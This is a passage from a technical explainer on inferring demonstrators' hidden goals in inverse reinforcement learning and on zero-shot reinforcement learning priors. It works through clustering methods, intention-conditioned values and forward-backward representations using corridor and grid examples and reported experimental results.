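| Assignment probability | 0.727 | 0.273 |

In the refitting step, this trajectory counts as 0.727 of a trajectory for the right-exit cluster and 0.273 of one for the left-exit cluster. Longer trajectories are easier to assign. Each further step to the right multiplies the odds of the right-exit goal by 4, so three more would raise its probability to 0.994.

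The goals that the method assigns also depend on $\beta$, which reflects how reliable the demonstrators are assumed to be. If walkers stepped towards their exit with probability only 0.6, both products would be 0.0576, and the same three steps would leave the goals equally likely.

After clustering, the learner can apply the assignment formula to a new demonstrator's trajectory and average the clusters' reward functions, weighted by the resulting probabilities. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that the best policy for this averaged reward has the highest expected return given that trajectory. A learner that applied the formula to its own actions would make the latching error.

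Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They set $K$ to 5, and the method returned two distinct policies and three copies. It gave one ambiguous trajectory from the puddle-ignoring expert a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert. In a highway simulator, a person drove in four styles, including a "Student" who avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road and a "Demolition" driver who hit every car. Given a new "Student" drive, the clustering learner earned more reward than either a learner that used only the new drive or one that pooled all the drives as if they shared a goal.

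### Letting the number of goals grow

EM needs a value for $K$, which is rarely known. In 2012, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed number with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new cluster. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the rule. Take one of $M$ trajectories and suppose the others already have clusters, with $M_k$ of them in cluster $k$. Before considering its actions, the prior probabilities are

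$$P(\text{join cluster } k) = \frac{M_k}{M - 1 + \alpha}, \qquad P(\text{open a new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{M - 1 + \alpha}.$$

Suppose there are ten trajectories, $\alpha = 1$, and nine of them are split into clusters of six and three. The prior probability that the remaining trajectory joins the cluster of six is 0.6, that it joins the cluster of three is 0.3, and that it starts a new cluster is 0.1. The method combines these probabilities with the likelihood of the trajectory's actions under each cluster's reward, using a new candidate reward for the new cluster. A trajectory that fits none of the existing goals is likely to start its own cluster. Under the prior alone, the expected number of clusters grows slowly, from 2.9 for 10 trajectories to 5.2 for 100.

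Choi and Kim compared the two approaches on a simulated highway with three agents. They measured the value lost by following the policy for the inferred reward instead of the agent's true optimal policy.

| Method | Clusters found | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|
| EM with at most 3 clusters | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM with at most 6 clusters | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Separate IRL for each trajectory | none | 0.52 |
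| Dirichlet process, two priors on rewards | 3.1 and 3.3 | 0.36 and 0.35 |

Giving EM the correct number of goals produced the worst result. EM can settle on a poor local solution, such as merging two agents, and extra clusters seem to have made this less likely. Both versions of EM also did worse than treating every trajectory separately, so clustering does not always make better use of the data. In a second test, on a grid with three reward functions and 40-step trajectories, Choi and Kim found that neither clustering method outperformed separate IRL with few trajectories per agent, but both did as the number grew.

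Bighashdel and colleagues extended the Dirichlet process to rewards computed by a neural network. All goals share the network's early layers, and each goal has its own output. The reward therefore does not have to be linear in the features. But like the earlier methods, theirs needs a model of the environment, which an offline learner may not have.

### Tutoring and hospital records

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) removes that requirement with a method called EM-EDM. It keeps the assignment step of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues but replaces IRL in the refitting step with energy-based distribution matching (EDM). In EDM, a neural network computes a number $f(s)[a]$ for each action in a state. The policy is proportional to $\exp(f(s)[a])$, and the sum $\sum_a \exp(f(s)[a])$ is an unnormalised estimate of how often the demonstrators visit the state.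 Training fits both the recorded actions and the recorded states, without running the policy or knowing the transition probabilities.

Islam applied EM-EDM to an online probability tutor. Before each problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, work on it with the tutor or study a worked solution. The state had 142 continuous features, such as average time per step and number of hints requested. An earlier EM method for the same kind of data used 17 discrete features. Of 128 students over two semesters, Islam kept the 53 whose test results improved enough, or stayed high, and treated their choices as near-optimal.

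| Accuracy in predicting students' choices | Behaviour cloning | EDM, one policy | EM-EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation, 53 students | 0.354 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Trained on 24 students, tested on 29 from a later semester | 0.328 | 0.669 | 0.745 |

The comparison with EDM is the most informative because it isolates the effect of clustering. Behaviour cloning did no better than guessing among three options, which suggests it is a weak baseline. In cross-validation, the gain from clustering was 0.058, about the same as the standard deviation across folds (0.05). The later-semester result is better evidence of generalisation, although EM-EDM divided its 24 training students among five clusters, or about five students per cluster.

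These scores measure how well the method predicts choices, not whether following its policies would help students learn. Islam also ran a classroom study with 104 students, in which a learned policy improved test scores over a baseline without adaptive guidance, but that policy came from EDM without the clustering. EM-EDM returns a policy for each cluster, not a reward function, so we can only assume that the clusters reflect different goals rather than different habits.

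Islam reports that EM-EDM's approach also worked on three hospital datasets on preventing septic shock. In hospitals, as in tutoring, assuming a single goal per trajectory may be too simple, because a clinician's priorities change with the patient's condition. A related method, THEMES, divides each trajectory into segments and then clusters the segments. It outperformed single-goal and other segmenting methods on the tutoring data and all three hospital datasets.

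### Grouping behaviour before fitting rewards

In EM, a bad reward estimate produces bad groups, which then make the next reward estimate worse. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this feedback by finding the groups before fitting any rewards. Their method, CoMI-IRL, has three stages:

1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector. It learns by *contrastive learning*: training pulls together two slightly altered encodings of the same trajectory and pushes apart the encodings of different trajectories. It also pulls segments of a trajectory towards the whole.
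2. The method links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected groups, without being told how many to find.
3. A standard single-goal method learns a reward for each group.

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations for each goal. The main competitor, Ess-InfoGAIL, learns groups and rewards together and needs a value for $K$ and a few labelled demonstrations. The table shows how well the groups found match the true goals, where 1 is a perfect match. They ran K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, directly on the raw trajectories.

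| Task and number of goals | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct $K$ | Ess-InfoGAIL, $K=12$ | K-means, correct $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pusher, 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker, 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Hopper, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Setting $K$ too large hurt Ess-InfoGAIL on every task. K-means also scored perfectly on two tasks, so the groups in those tasks were easy to find. The difference between running forwards and backwards is also much more obvious than the differences between most human goals.

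Grouping demonstrations by behaviour can divide a single goal into several groups, as the Reacher result shows. Each of the six goals was a position that a robot arm had to touch, but CoMI-IRL found twelve groups because it split every goal by whether the elbow bent up or down. Splitting each goal exactly in half would score about 0.84, the figure in the table. Mone and colleagues regard the finer groups as an advantage because they let a user choose the elbow position. For recovering goals, however, the split is a mistake, because the true reward depended only on the distance to the target.

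The learned rewards were also compared with the true ones, using a distance that is 0 for equivalent reward functions and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. On Reacher, rewards learned from single groups had a distance of 0.71 at best. Combining the rewards of the two groups that shared a target reduced this to 0.54, but that requires knowing which groups share a target. On Hopper, the best reward still had a distance of 0.56 even though the demonstrations were grouped perfectly, so correct groups are not enough to recover the goals. The last stage uses algorithms that run the policy in the environment, so only the grouping is offline.

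### What makes a hidden goal recoverable

Separate goals are hard to recover partly because single actions may not reveal them. Suppose each record contains one walker's turn at a junction, with 60% going left and 40% right. Two kinds of walker with fixed goals would produce these records, but so would identical walkers who choose at random. If each record instead contains two visits by the same person, fixed goals give 60% left-left, 40% right-right and no mixed records, whereas random choice gives 48% mixed records. Clustering therefore depends on several actions sharing one hidden goal, as do methods that encode intentions as continuous vectors.

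Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves a related result for a different hidden variable. The dataset contains observations and the identity $e$ of each demonstrator, but no actions. Schur's example is a video of a television that changes channel. With one viewer, nobody can tell whether the viewer is using a remote control or the television is faulty. If the rate of switching differs between viewers, and viewers can affect the television only through their actions, the difference must come from what they do. Formally, the probability of the next observation $o'$ is a mixture over $k$ hidden actions:

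$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_{a=1}^{k} p(o' \mid o, a)\, \pi_e(a \mid o).$$

All demonstrators share the dynamics $p(o' \mid o,a)$, and only their policies $\pi_e$ differ. Schur proves that both can be recovered, up to the names of the actions, if the policies are sufficiently diverse. The theorem requires a known $k$, at least $k$ demonstrators, and hidden actions with distinguishable effects. Of all the factorisations that fit the data, the true one has the hidden actions' effects closest together. A few labelled actions can then determine the names if the effects vary continuously across observations.

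The "sufficiently diverse" condition is demanding. With two hidden actions, it means that, in every state, one demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Suppose pressing a button always changes the channel, and two viewers press it 10% and 50% of the time. The two most similar effects that fit these records are a 10% and a 50% chance of switching, with each viewer always taking a different action. The method would return these instead of the true chances, which are 0% for not pressing and 100% for pressing. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the observed distributions, so it does not establish how much data is enough.

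Schur's result does not directly solve the problem of hidden goals, because it recovers the demonstrators' behaviour rather than their goals and needs demonstrator labels, which multi-intention IRL usually lacks. It does suggest that variation between demonstrators can be useful evidence when the analyst knows what they have in common.

Even if we know a demonstrator's policy perfectly, infinitely many rewards would make it optimal. A walker who always turns right may value the right exit at $+1$, or may value the left exit at $-1$ and be indifferent to the right one. Both rewards fit this behaviour, but if a third exit opened straight ahead, only the first would still favour turning right. IRL methods add a criterion to choose among such rewards. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues choose the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. When they fitted a single trajectory that followed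 a shortest path and missed the puddles, the method inferred a penalty for puddles. But someone indifferent to puddles might have taken the same path, since it was one of many shortest paths.

### Poor skill or a different goal

A demonstrator who pursues one goal badly can look like one who pursues another well. In the policy formula of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, reversing the signs of both $\theta$ and $\beta$ leaves every action probability unchanged. The "Demolition" driver may be competent and want collisions, or may want to avoid them and consistently choose the worst action. Fixing $\beta$ at a positive number rules out the second explanation by assumption. A milder ambiguity arises because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a strong preference pursued carelessly looks like a weak one pursued carefully.

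Other work makes the opposite assumption. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that all demonstrators share one optimal policy and differ only in skill. They model the state-action pairs recorded from demonstrator $i$ as

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, \rho^*(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, \rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a),$$

where $\rho^*$ comes from the optimal policy, $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ from a worse one, and $\alpha_i$ is the demonstrator's skill. The method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, converts its predictions into scores for how likely each pair is to be optimal, re-estimates the skills and repeats. Like Schur's theorem, it needs demonstrator labels and differences between demonstrators.

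With six simulated demonstrators whose skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error in the estimated skills was below 0.004 on every task. When the skills ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the errors rose to between 0.03 and 0.13. The estimates were too high but still ranked the demonstrators correctly on average. In this harder test, between 43% and 79% of the pairs that the offline stage labelled optimal were optimal. A second stage raised this to at least 88%, but it let the learner act in the environment.

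Swapping $\rho^*$ with $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ and $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ gives the same data, so the method can mistake the worst demonstrators for the best. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few labels, and a single query worked about as well as five. This works because they assume all demonstrators share a goal. Suppose one regular in the corridor turns right on 90% of days and another on 10%, because they usually want different exits. The model fits both perfectly by assigning them skills of 0.9 and 0.1, although each always reaches the exit they want. An expert cannot correct this by judging whether a right turn is optimal, because the answer depends on which person's goal is used to judge it.

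Separating skill from goals therefore requires information beyond the recorded states and actions, such as a measure of the outcome. Islam uses one when selecting students by test results. Later experiments in the dissertation support paying attention to quality, since weaker demonstrations reduced performance when added unranked and became useful once ranked. But selecting by outcome also involves an assumption about goals. Islam notes that some students aim to learn, some to finish quickly and some to do neither. A student who wanted to finish quickly, and did so efficiently, could still fail a selection based on learning gains.

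## Training for many possible goals instead of the demonstrator's own

A learner often doesn't need to recover the demonstrator's goal, which would require labels, outcome measures or strong assumptions. In the corridor example, relabelling the recorded turns with a new reward gave the right policy regardless of the walkers' goals. A learner can do this in advance for many goals. It imposes a set of goals, estimates how useful each recorded transition would be for each goal, and trains a single policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ that takes the goal as an input. Here $z$ is an imposed goal, whether or not any demonstrator pursued it.

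The most ambitious version is *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, where the method must produce a good policy for a new reward function supplied after training, without training further. The demonstrators' goals then matter mainly because they affect which transitions the dataset contains, and they matter less than the designer's choice of training goals.

### Values conditioned on an intention

Ghosh and colleagues developed this idea for *passive data*, such as video, which shows states but neither actions nor rewards. Their *intention-conditioned value function* (ICVF) is

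$$V(s, s_+, z) = \mathbb{E}_{P_z}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s_+) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $P_z$ gives the state-to-state transitions of an agent that acts optimally for the reward $r_z$. It is an occupancy measure without the factor $1-\gamma$, and it starts from a state alone because the data contain no actions.

With finitely many states, $P_z$ is a matrix, and $P_z^t$ gives the probabilities of being in each state after $t$ steps. The discounted sum of these powers is $M_z = (I - \gamma P_z)^{-1}$. If $e_s$ is the vector with a 1 in the position of state $s$ and 0 elsewhere, then

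$$V(s, s_+, z) = e_s^\top M_z\, e_{s_+}.$$

The state, the intention and the outcome each enter through a factor of their own. Real problems have too many states for such a matrix, so Ghosh and colleagues keep the structure and learn a smaller version of each factor:

$$\hat V(s, s_+, z) = \phi(s)^\top\, T(z)\, \psi(s_+).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(s_+)$ are vectors of $d$ numbers and $T(z)$ is a $d \times d$ matrix.

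The factorisation makes $\phi(s)$ reusable. The value of any reward $r$ under intention $z$ is the sum of $r(s_+)V(s,s_+,z)$ over outcomes. Substituting the learned form gives

$$V_r^z(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top \theta, \qquad \theta = T(z)\sum_{s_+} r(s_+)\,\psi(s_+).$$

The vector $\theta$ does not depend on $s$. A later learner that already has $\phi$ therefore needs to find only $d$ weights to represent the values of a new task. If the squared error of $\hat V$, summed over all $s$ and $s_+$, is at most $\epsilon$ for each intention, then this $\theta$ satisfies

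$$\sum_s \left(V_r^z(s) - \phi(s)^\top \theta\right)^2 \le \epsilon \sum_{s_+} r(s_+)^2.$$

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum over outcomes. The bound is $\epsilon$ for a reward of 1 in a single state and $1000\,\epsilon$ for a reward of 1 in each of a thousand states, so the guarantee is weaker for rewards spread over many states. The guarantee also covers only the intentions in the training set, and it does not specify how much data a learner needs to reach a given $\epsilon$.

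### Deciding which transitions fit a goal

Ghosh and colleagues impose the goals of reaching particular states from the dataset, so $r_z(s)$ is 1 at the goal state and 0 elsewhere. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a recorded transition $(s,s')$, a possible outcome $s_+$ and a goal $z$, all at random.
2. Estimate the transition's advantage for that goal, $A = r_z(s) + \gamma \hat V(s',z,z) - \hat V(s,z,z)$. The term $\hat V(s,z,z)$ is the current estimate of how well an agent pursuing $z$ from state $s$ will do at $z$.
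3. Move $\hat V(s,s_+,z)$ towards $\mathbf{1}(s=s_+) + \gamma \hat V(s',s_+,z)$, with weight $\alpha$ if $A$ is positive and $1-\alpha$ if it is negative.

The parameter $\alpha$ is set to 0.9, so a transition that looks like progress towards $z$ counts nine times as much as one that does not. This weighting adapts the expectile from implicit Q-learning, but the sign of the advantage sets the weight for every outcome $s_+$, including those unrelated to $z$.

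In the corridor, 40% of walkers turned right. For the right-exit goal, right turns have a positive advantage and left turns a negative one. The weighted share of right turns is therefore $0.36/(0.36+0.06) = 0.857$, which again gives the junction a value of 0.77 instead of 0.9. Reweighting the same records for the left-exit goal gives 0.84. Neither calculation requires knowing where any walker wanted to go. However, the mix of walkers still affects the estimates. For an agent seeking the right exit, arriving at the left one is valued at 0.13, when the correct value is 0.

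### What the video experiments found

The method learns features rather than a policy, so Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the features helped a second learner that had a smaller dataset with actions and rewards. The passive data in their maze tests were a million frames of a simulated four-legged robot walking to different places, and the second learner had 250,000 labelled transitions. Pretraining raised the score from 0.45 to 0.66 in one medium maze and from 0.45 to 0.75 in another. A learner with actions and rewards for the whole passive dataset scored 0.75 in both. In two large mazes, pretraining raised the scores from 0.18 to 0.32 and from 0.26 to 0.35. Modelling only the behaviour policy's intention reduced performance in the large mazes but not in the medium ones.

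XMagical is a simulated benchmark in which agents with four different bodies sweep blocks into a zone. The second learner controlled a gripper and had 10,000 labelled transitions. The passive videos contained either 150,000 frames of the same gripper or 150,000 frames from each of three stick-shaped agents. Several pretraining methods learned useful features from videos of the gripper. When the videos showed the other bodies, only the ICVF led to good performance, and a competing method that guessed the missing actions failed completely.

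For four Atari games, the team collected about 90 minutes of YouTube footage per game. The videos had shifted colours and overlaid text, and someone had filmed one of them off a screen with a phone. The second learner had 100,000 labelled frames, or about 30 minutes of play. ICVF features beat the alternatives by a large margin on three of the four games, and a method that predicts the next state came second.

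These 2023 results are good evidence that a learner can use recordings without actions or rewards. They are weaker evidence about conflicting goals, because every agent in XMagical was doing the same task that the second learner had to do, and only the maze data showed agents heading for different places.

### Luck mistaken for intention

The training loop computes the advantage from a single recorded next state. If chance affects that state, a lucky outcome looks like a deliberate one.

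Suppose walkers come to a machine that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever they do. Its true value is 0.5. Training gives each win a weight of 0.9 and each loss a weight of 0.1, so the estimate $m$ settles where $0.9(1-m) = 0.1m$, which gives $m = 0.9$. A learner offered a choice between the machine and a sure 0.7 takes the machine and loses 0.2 on average. In general, a machine that pays 1 with probability $p$ gets the value

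$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}.$$

Any machine that pays more than about 21% of the time therefore looks better than a guaranteed 0.7. The error also compounds. If a route succeeds only when two such coin flips both land heads, its true value is 0.25, but the estimate is 0.81.

The separate Q-function in Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning would correctly value the machine at 0.5. But fitting it requires knowing which outcomes followed the same action. In a video without action labels, people who all pressed one button and had mixed luck look the same as people who pressed different buttons.

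Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the bias but say it disappears when the dynamics are deterministic and was not a major problem in their experiments. They name two more complicated techniques that can correct it: *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and colleagues, 2022), which separates what an agent can control from what it cannot, and *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor and colleagues, 2022). Many researchers still accept the bias. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses the same action-free estimate for reaching goals and reports that it works well in practice, although it is too optimistic when outcomes depend partly on chance. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), which applies expectiles to returns over several steps, says its method should tolerate a little randomness but is unsuitable for highly random environments.

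A hidden context can have the same effect. If the floor is icy on some days and the records omit this, the learner attributes the better results on dry days to skilful walking, and its estimates shift towards what is possible in the best conditions.

### Goals drawn at random

A user may want a robot to do something other than reach a recorded state, such as run at a certain speed or visit some places while avoiding others. An agent can prepare for such tasks by training on reward functions drawn from a broad distribution, or *prior*.

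The simplest approach is UBER, from *Unsupervised Behavior Extraction via Random Intent Priors* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It uses the output of a neural network with random weights as a reward, relabels the dataset with this reward, and trains a policy on it offline. Repeating this with new random weights produces a library of policies. On a new task, the learner can act in the environment. At every step, it chooses among these policies and one new policy, favouring those whose actions have higher estimated value.

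Hu and colleagues give three theoretical reasons to expect this to work. First, every policy is optimal for some reward. This is the same ambiguity that troubles inverse reinforcement learning, but here it is convenient, because it means that rewards can in principle produce any behaviour. Second, under the assumption that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, they bound the shortfall for a goal $z$ by a quantity proportional to

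$$\sqrt{\frac{C_z\, d^2 H^3 \log(dN|\mathcal{Z}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset, $d$ the number of features, $H$ the length of an episode, $|\mathcal{Z}|$ the number of goals and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Going from 1 goal to 256 adds only 5.5 to the logarithm. The coverage term $C_z$ matters much more. It grows as the data contain less of what the best policy for $z$ would do, so imposing a goal does not create evidence about how to reach it.

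The third result is that, for a dataset of size $M$, roughly $\sqrt{M}$ random reward functions, up to logarithmic factors, can be combined linearly to approximate the true reward, with a mean squared error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$. For a million transitions, that is on the order of a thousand reward functions. But even if a combination of the random rewards approximates the true reward well, none of the policies trained on them may be optimal for it. Suppose one random reward function gives 1, 0 and 0.8 in three rooms and another gives 0, 1 and 0.8. The two policies go to the first and second rooms, but if the true reward is the sum of the two, the third room is best.

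The library helped a great deal. In one medium-sized maze, UBER scored 92 after 100,000 steps of interaction, while a learner that had the true rewards for the recorded data scored 80 and one that reused a cloned policy scored 0. By 500,000 steps, the learner with true rewards had overtaken UBER, 99 to 94. In the smallest mazes, the cloned policy did as well as UBER. Hu and colleagues also tried giving every transition the same average reward. This alone could produce nearly optimal policies on the original task, so some of the benefit may come from offline methods staying close to good data, although random rewards did consistently better than the average reward.

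Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, replace the library with a single policy and remove the need for interaction. An encoder network compresses a set of states and their rewards into a vector $z$. A decoder predicts the reward at other states from $z$, while a penalty limits how much information $z$ can carry. They then freeze the trained encoder and train a policy that takes $z$ as an input, using implicit Q-learning and rewards drawn from the prior. For a new task, the user supplies a few states with their rewards, the encoder computes $z$, and the policy uses it to choose actions.

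Frans and colleagues use a prior that mixes three kinds of reward in equal parts: a single goal state, a random linear function of the state, and a small random neural network. They avoid completely random functions because these can't be compressed. If every state's reward is independent, a few examples can't be used to predict the rest. Earlier zero-shot methods did well either at reaching goals or on structured rewards such as running speed, and Frans and colleagues report that their method was the first to do well on both consistently.

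### The forward-backward representation

An encoder trained on sampled rewards works only for rewards that resemble the samples. Touati and Ollivier sought a way to cover every reward at once in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). Their *forward-backward representation* consists of two functions. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where a policy goes after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the backward function $B(s_+)$ summarises how a policy can reach $s_+$. Training looks for functions whose product gives the discounted future visits to $s_+$, relative to how often $s_+$ appears in the data:

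$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s_+) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s_+), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

For a new reward $r$, the user computes $z = \mathbb{E}_{s_+}\left[r(s_+)B(s_+)\right]$ by averaging over states in the data. The rule for choosing actions then follows in one line:

$$Q^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s_+}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s_+)\, r(s_+)\right] = F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest value under its own Q-function, so no single change of action can improve it, which makes it optimal. If the product matches the future visits exactly for every $z$, the representation contains an optimal policy for every reward function. In practice $z$ has a limited number of dimensions, often between 50 and 500, so many different rewards share the same $z$ and therefore the same policy. The guarantee then covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the components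 of $B$.

Unlike the ICVF, this method uses action labels, and its squared-error training averages over the outcomes of each action, so it does not overvalue actions that succeeded by luck. But it brings back other problems. It draws values of $z$ at random during training, so its objective depends on a distribution over tasks even though it uses no rewards from the data. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls it "pseudo reward-free". Each update also needs $F$ at the action that $\pi_z$ would take next, which may not appear in the data. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can cause extrapolation errors, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more conservative version designed for small datasets with little variety. The representation also describes only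 the dynamics in its training data, and can fail when they change.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler variant that fits only the behaviour policy's future visits and then derives policies for different $z$ from them. Its results therefore depend again on the demonstrators' mixture of goals. In the corridor, the variant would correctly turn right at the junction. But one step earlier, it would assign walking on a value of 0.324 instead of 0.81, because that value is calculated as if the agent will then turn like a typical walker.

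### Optimising the average over a prior

Random networks, goal states and the forward-backward representation are all indirect ways to prepare for unknown tasks. Researchers usually judge the result by average return over a set of test tasks, which suggests training for that average directly. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, shows how. Let $\beta$ be a prior over reward functions, and let $\Phi$ be the rule that turns a reward function into a vector $z = \Phi(r)$. The *zero-shot loss* is

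$$\ell_\beta(\Phi, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\right],$$

the negative of the average return when each reward gets the policy assigned to its $z$. With unlimited memory the problem would be trivial, because $z$ could be the whole reward function. With a short $z$, the method has to decide which rewards will share a policy.

Ollivier considers several priors that assume little about the task:

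- Under the *white-noise* prior, the reward at each state is independent of the reward at every other.
- The *smooth* prior, based on a quantity called the Dirichlet norm, makes large differences in reward between consecutive states unlikely.
- The *scattered* prior places rewards of random size at $k$ random states and zero elsewhere. With $k=1$ and a positive reward it is ordinary goal-reaching. As $k$ grows, with suitable scaling, it approaches white noise.

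For any prior and any rule $\Phi$, the best policy for a given $z$ is the optimal policy for $r_z$, the average of all the reward functions that map to that $z$. This is because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return on the average reward. A Markov decision process with a single known reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. A policy therefore doesn't need to act at random to be optimal, even when it is uncertain which of these rewards is the true one.

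In the corridor, suppose $z$ carries no information about a new visitor, who wants the left exit with probability 0.6. The average reward is 0.6 at the left exit and 0.4 at the right, so the best policy always turns left. A method that minimises the zero-shot loss can therefore fail some users completely. Ollivier also considers subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance of the return across rewards. Variance is not linear in the reward, so the argument for a deterministic policy no longer applies. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy in the corridor turns left about 60% of the time.

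The loss becomes practical when $z$ is linear in the reward. Let $g(s)$ be a vector of features to learn, and let $z$ hold the weights that best approximate $r(s)$ by $g(s)^\top z$. Under the white-noise prior, the average reward is exactly $r_z(s) = g(s)^\top z$, and the loss becomes

$$\ell_\beta = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[z^\top \psi^{\pi_z}\right],$$

where $\psi^{\pi_z}$ is the expected discounted sum of the features that $\pi_z$ encounters from the starting states. The vector $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $C^{-1}$, where $C = \mathbb{E}[g(s)g(s)^\top]$. With a suitable definition of the best approximation, the same formula covers the smooth prior. A learner can now sample short vectors $z$ and never has to generate a random reward for every state. It alternates between improving $\pi_z$ for the reward $g(s)^\top z$ and increasing $g(s)^\top z$ at the states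 that $\pi_z$ visits. This is almost the procedure of VISR, a 2019 method that its designers had built to produce diverse skills. Ollivier derives a separate formula for scattered rewards, and a learner can train on a mixture of priors by alternating between their losses. The contribution is mathematical, and Ollivier presents the algorithms as possible implementations.

Frans and colleagues had ruled out priors like white noise as impossible to compress. The two positions are compatible because the decoder used by Frans and colleagues has to predict the reward at new states, which white noise makes impossible. Ollivier's loss only requires the policy to earn some reward, and knowing about a few high-reward states is enough for that.

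### Why some priors give narrow features

Knowing about a few places can also be a serious limitation. Suppose an agent can go straight to any of ten rooms and stay there. The rewards are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, following a normal distribution, and $z$ is a single number, $z = \sum_s g(s)r(s)$, with the squares of the ten values $g(s)$ summing to 1. Given $z$, the average reward in room $s$ is $z\,g(s)$. If $z$ is positive, the best policy goes to the room where $g$ is largest, and if it is negative, to the room where $g$ is smallest. The expected reward is then

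$$0.40 \times \left(\max_s g(s) - \min_s g(s)\right).$$

This is largest when $g$ is 0.71 in one room, $-0.71$ in another and 0 in the other eight, which gives 0.56. A feature that contrasts five rooms with the other five gives only 0.25. The optimal feature therefore compares only two rooms, and the policy goes to the better one and ignores the rest. Training reinforces this narrowing because the policy visits the room where the feature is most extreme, and the update makes the feature more extreme there.

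Ollivier proves that this happens with one feature under any Gaussian prior, including the smooth one, which only changes which two states are compared. It also holds approximately in any environment where the agent can reach every state and stay there, if $\gamma$ is close to 1. The resulting behaviour is optimal for the stated prior, so the problem is a mismatch between the prior and the tasks people care about. If the real task is to reach a single rewarding room, the two-room feature gives $z=0$ for eight of the ten possible rooms, so the agent cannot distinguish between those eight. Under a prior over single goals, the best feature would instead have a different value in every room, and one number would be enough to identify the goal.

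Mixing priors should reduce this problem, but Ollivier says it is unclear by how much. There is no reason to expect the forward-backward representation to be optimal for any given prior, but it is trained to represent the long-run movements of many policies, so it is less likely to leave out most of the environment.

All these methods also assume that the user can state the reward at deployment, although they don't require knowing what the demonstrators wanted. If the reward is uncertain and the agent could learn more about it while acting, Ollivier recommends methods designed to adapt during deployment.

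### How the prior governs generalisation

The choice of prior has measurable effects. Most zero-shot methods draw $z$ uniformly from all directions in a $d$-dimensional space. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that this wastes most of the training.

For a reward $g(s)^\top z$, the return of a policy is $z^\top \psi^\pi$, where $\psi^\pi$ is the discounted sum of the features it encounters. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $\psi^\pi$ across policies, the variance in return between policies is $z^\top \Sigma z$. Averaged over all directions of a unit vector $z$, this is

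$$\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance in all directions. Physics limits what a robot can do, so if the total stays bounded as $d$ grows, the differences between policies shrink. Going from 50 to 1,000 dimensions then cuts the variance by a factor of 20. On a typical training task, good and bad policies earn almost the same, and noise in training can hide the difference.

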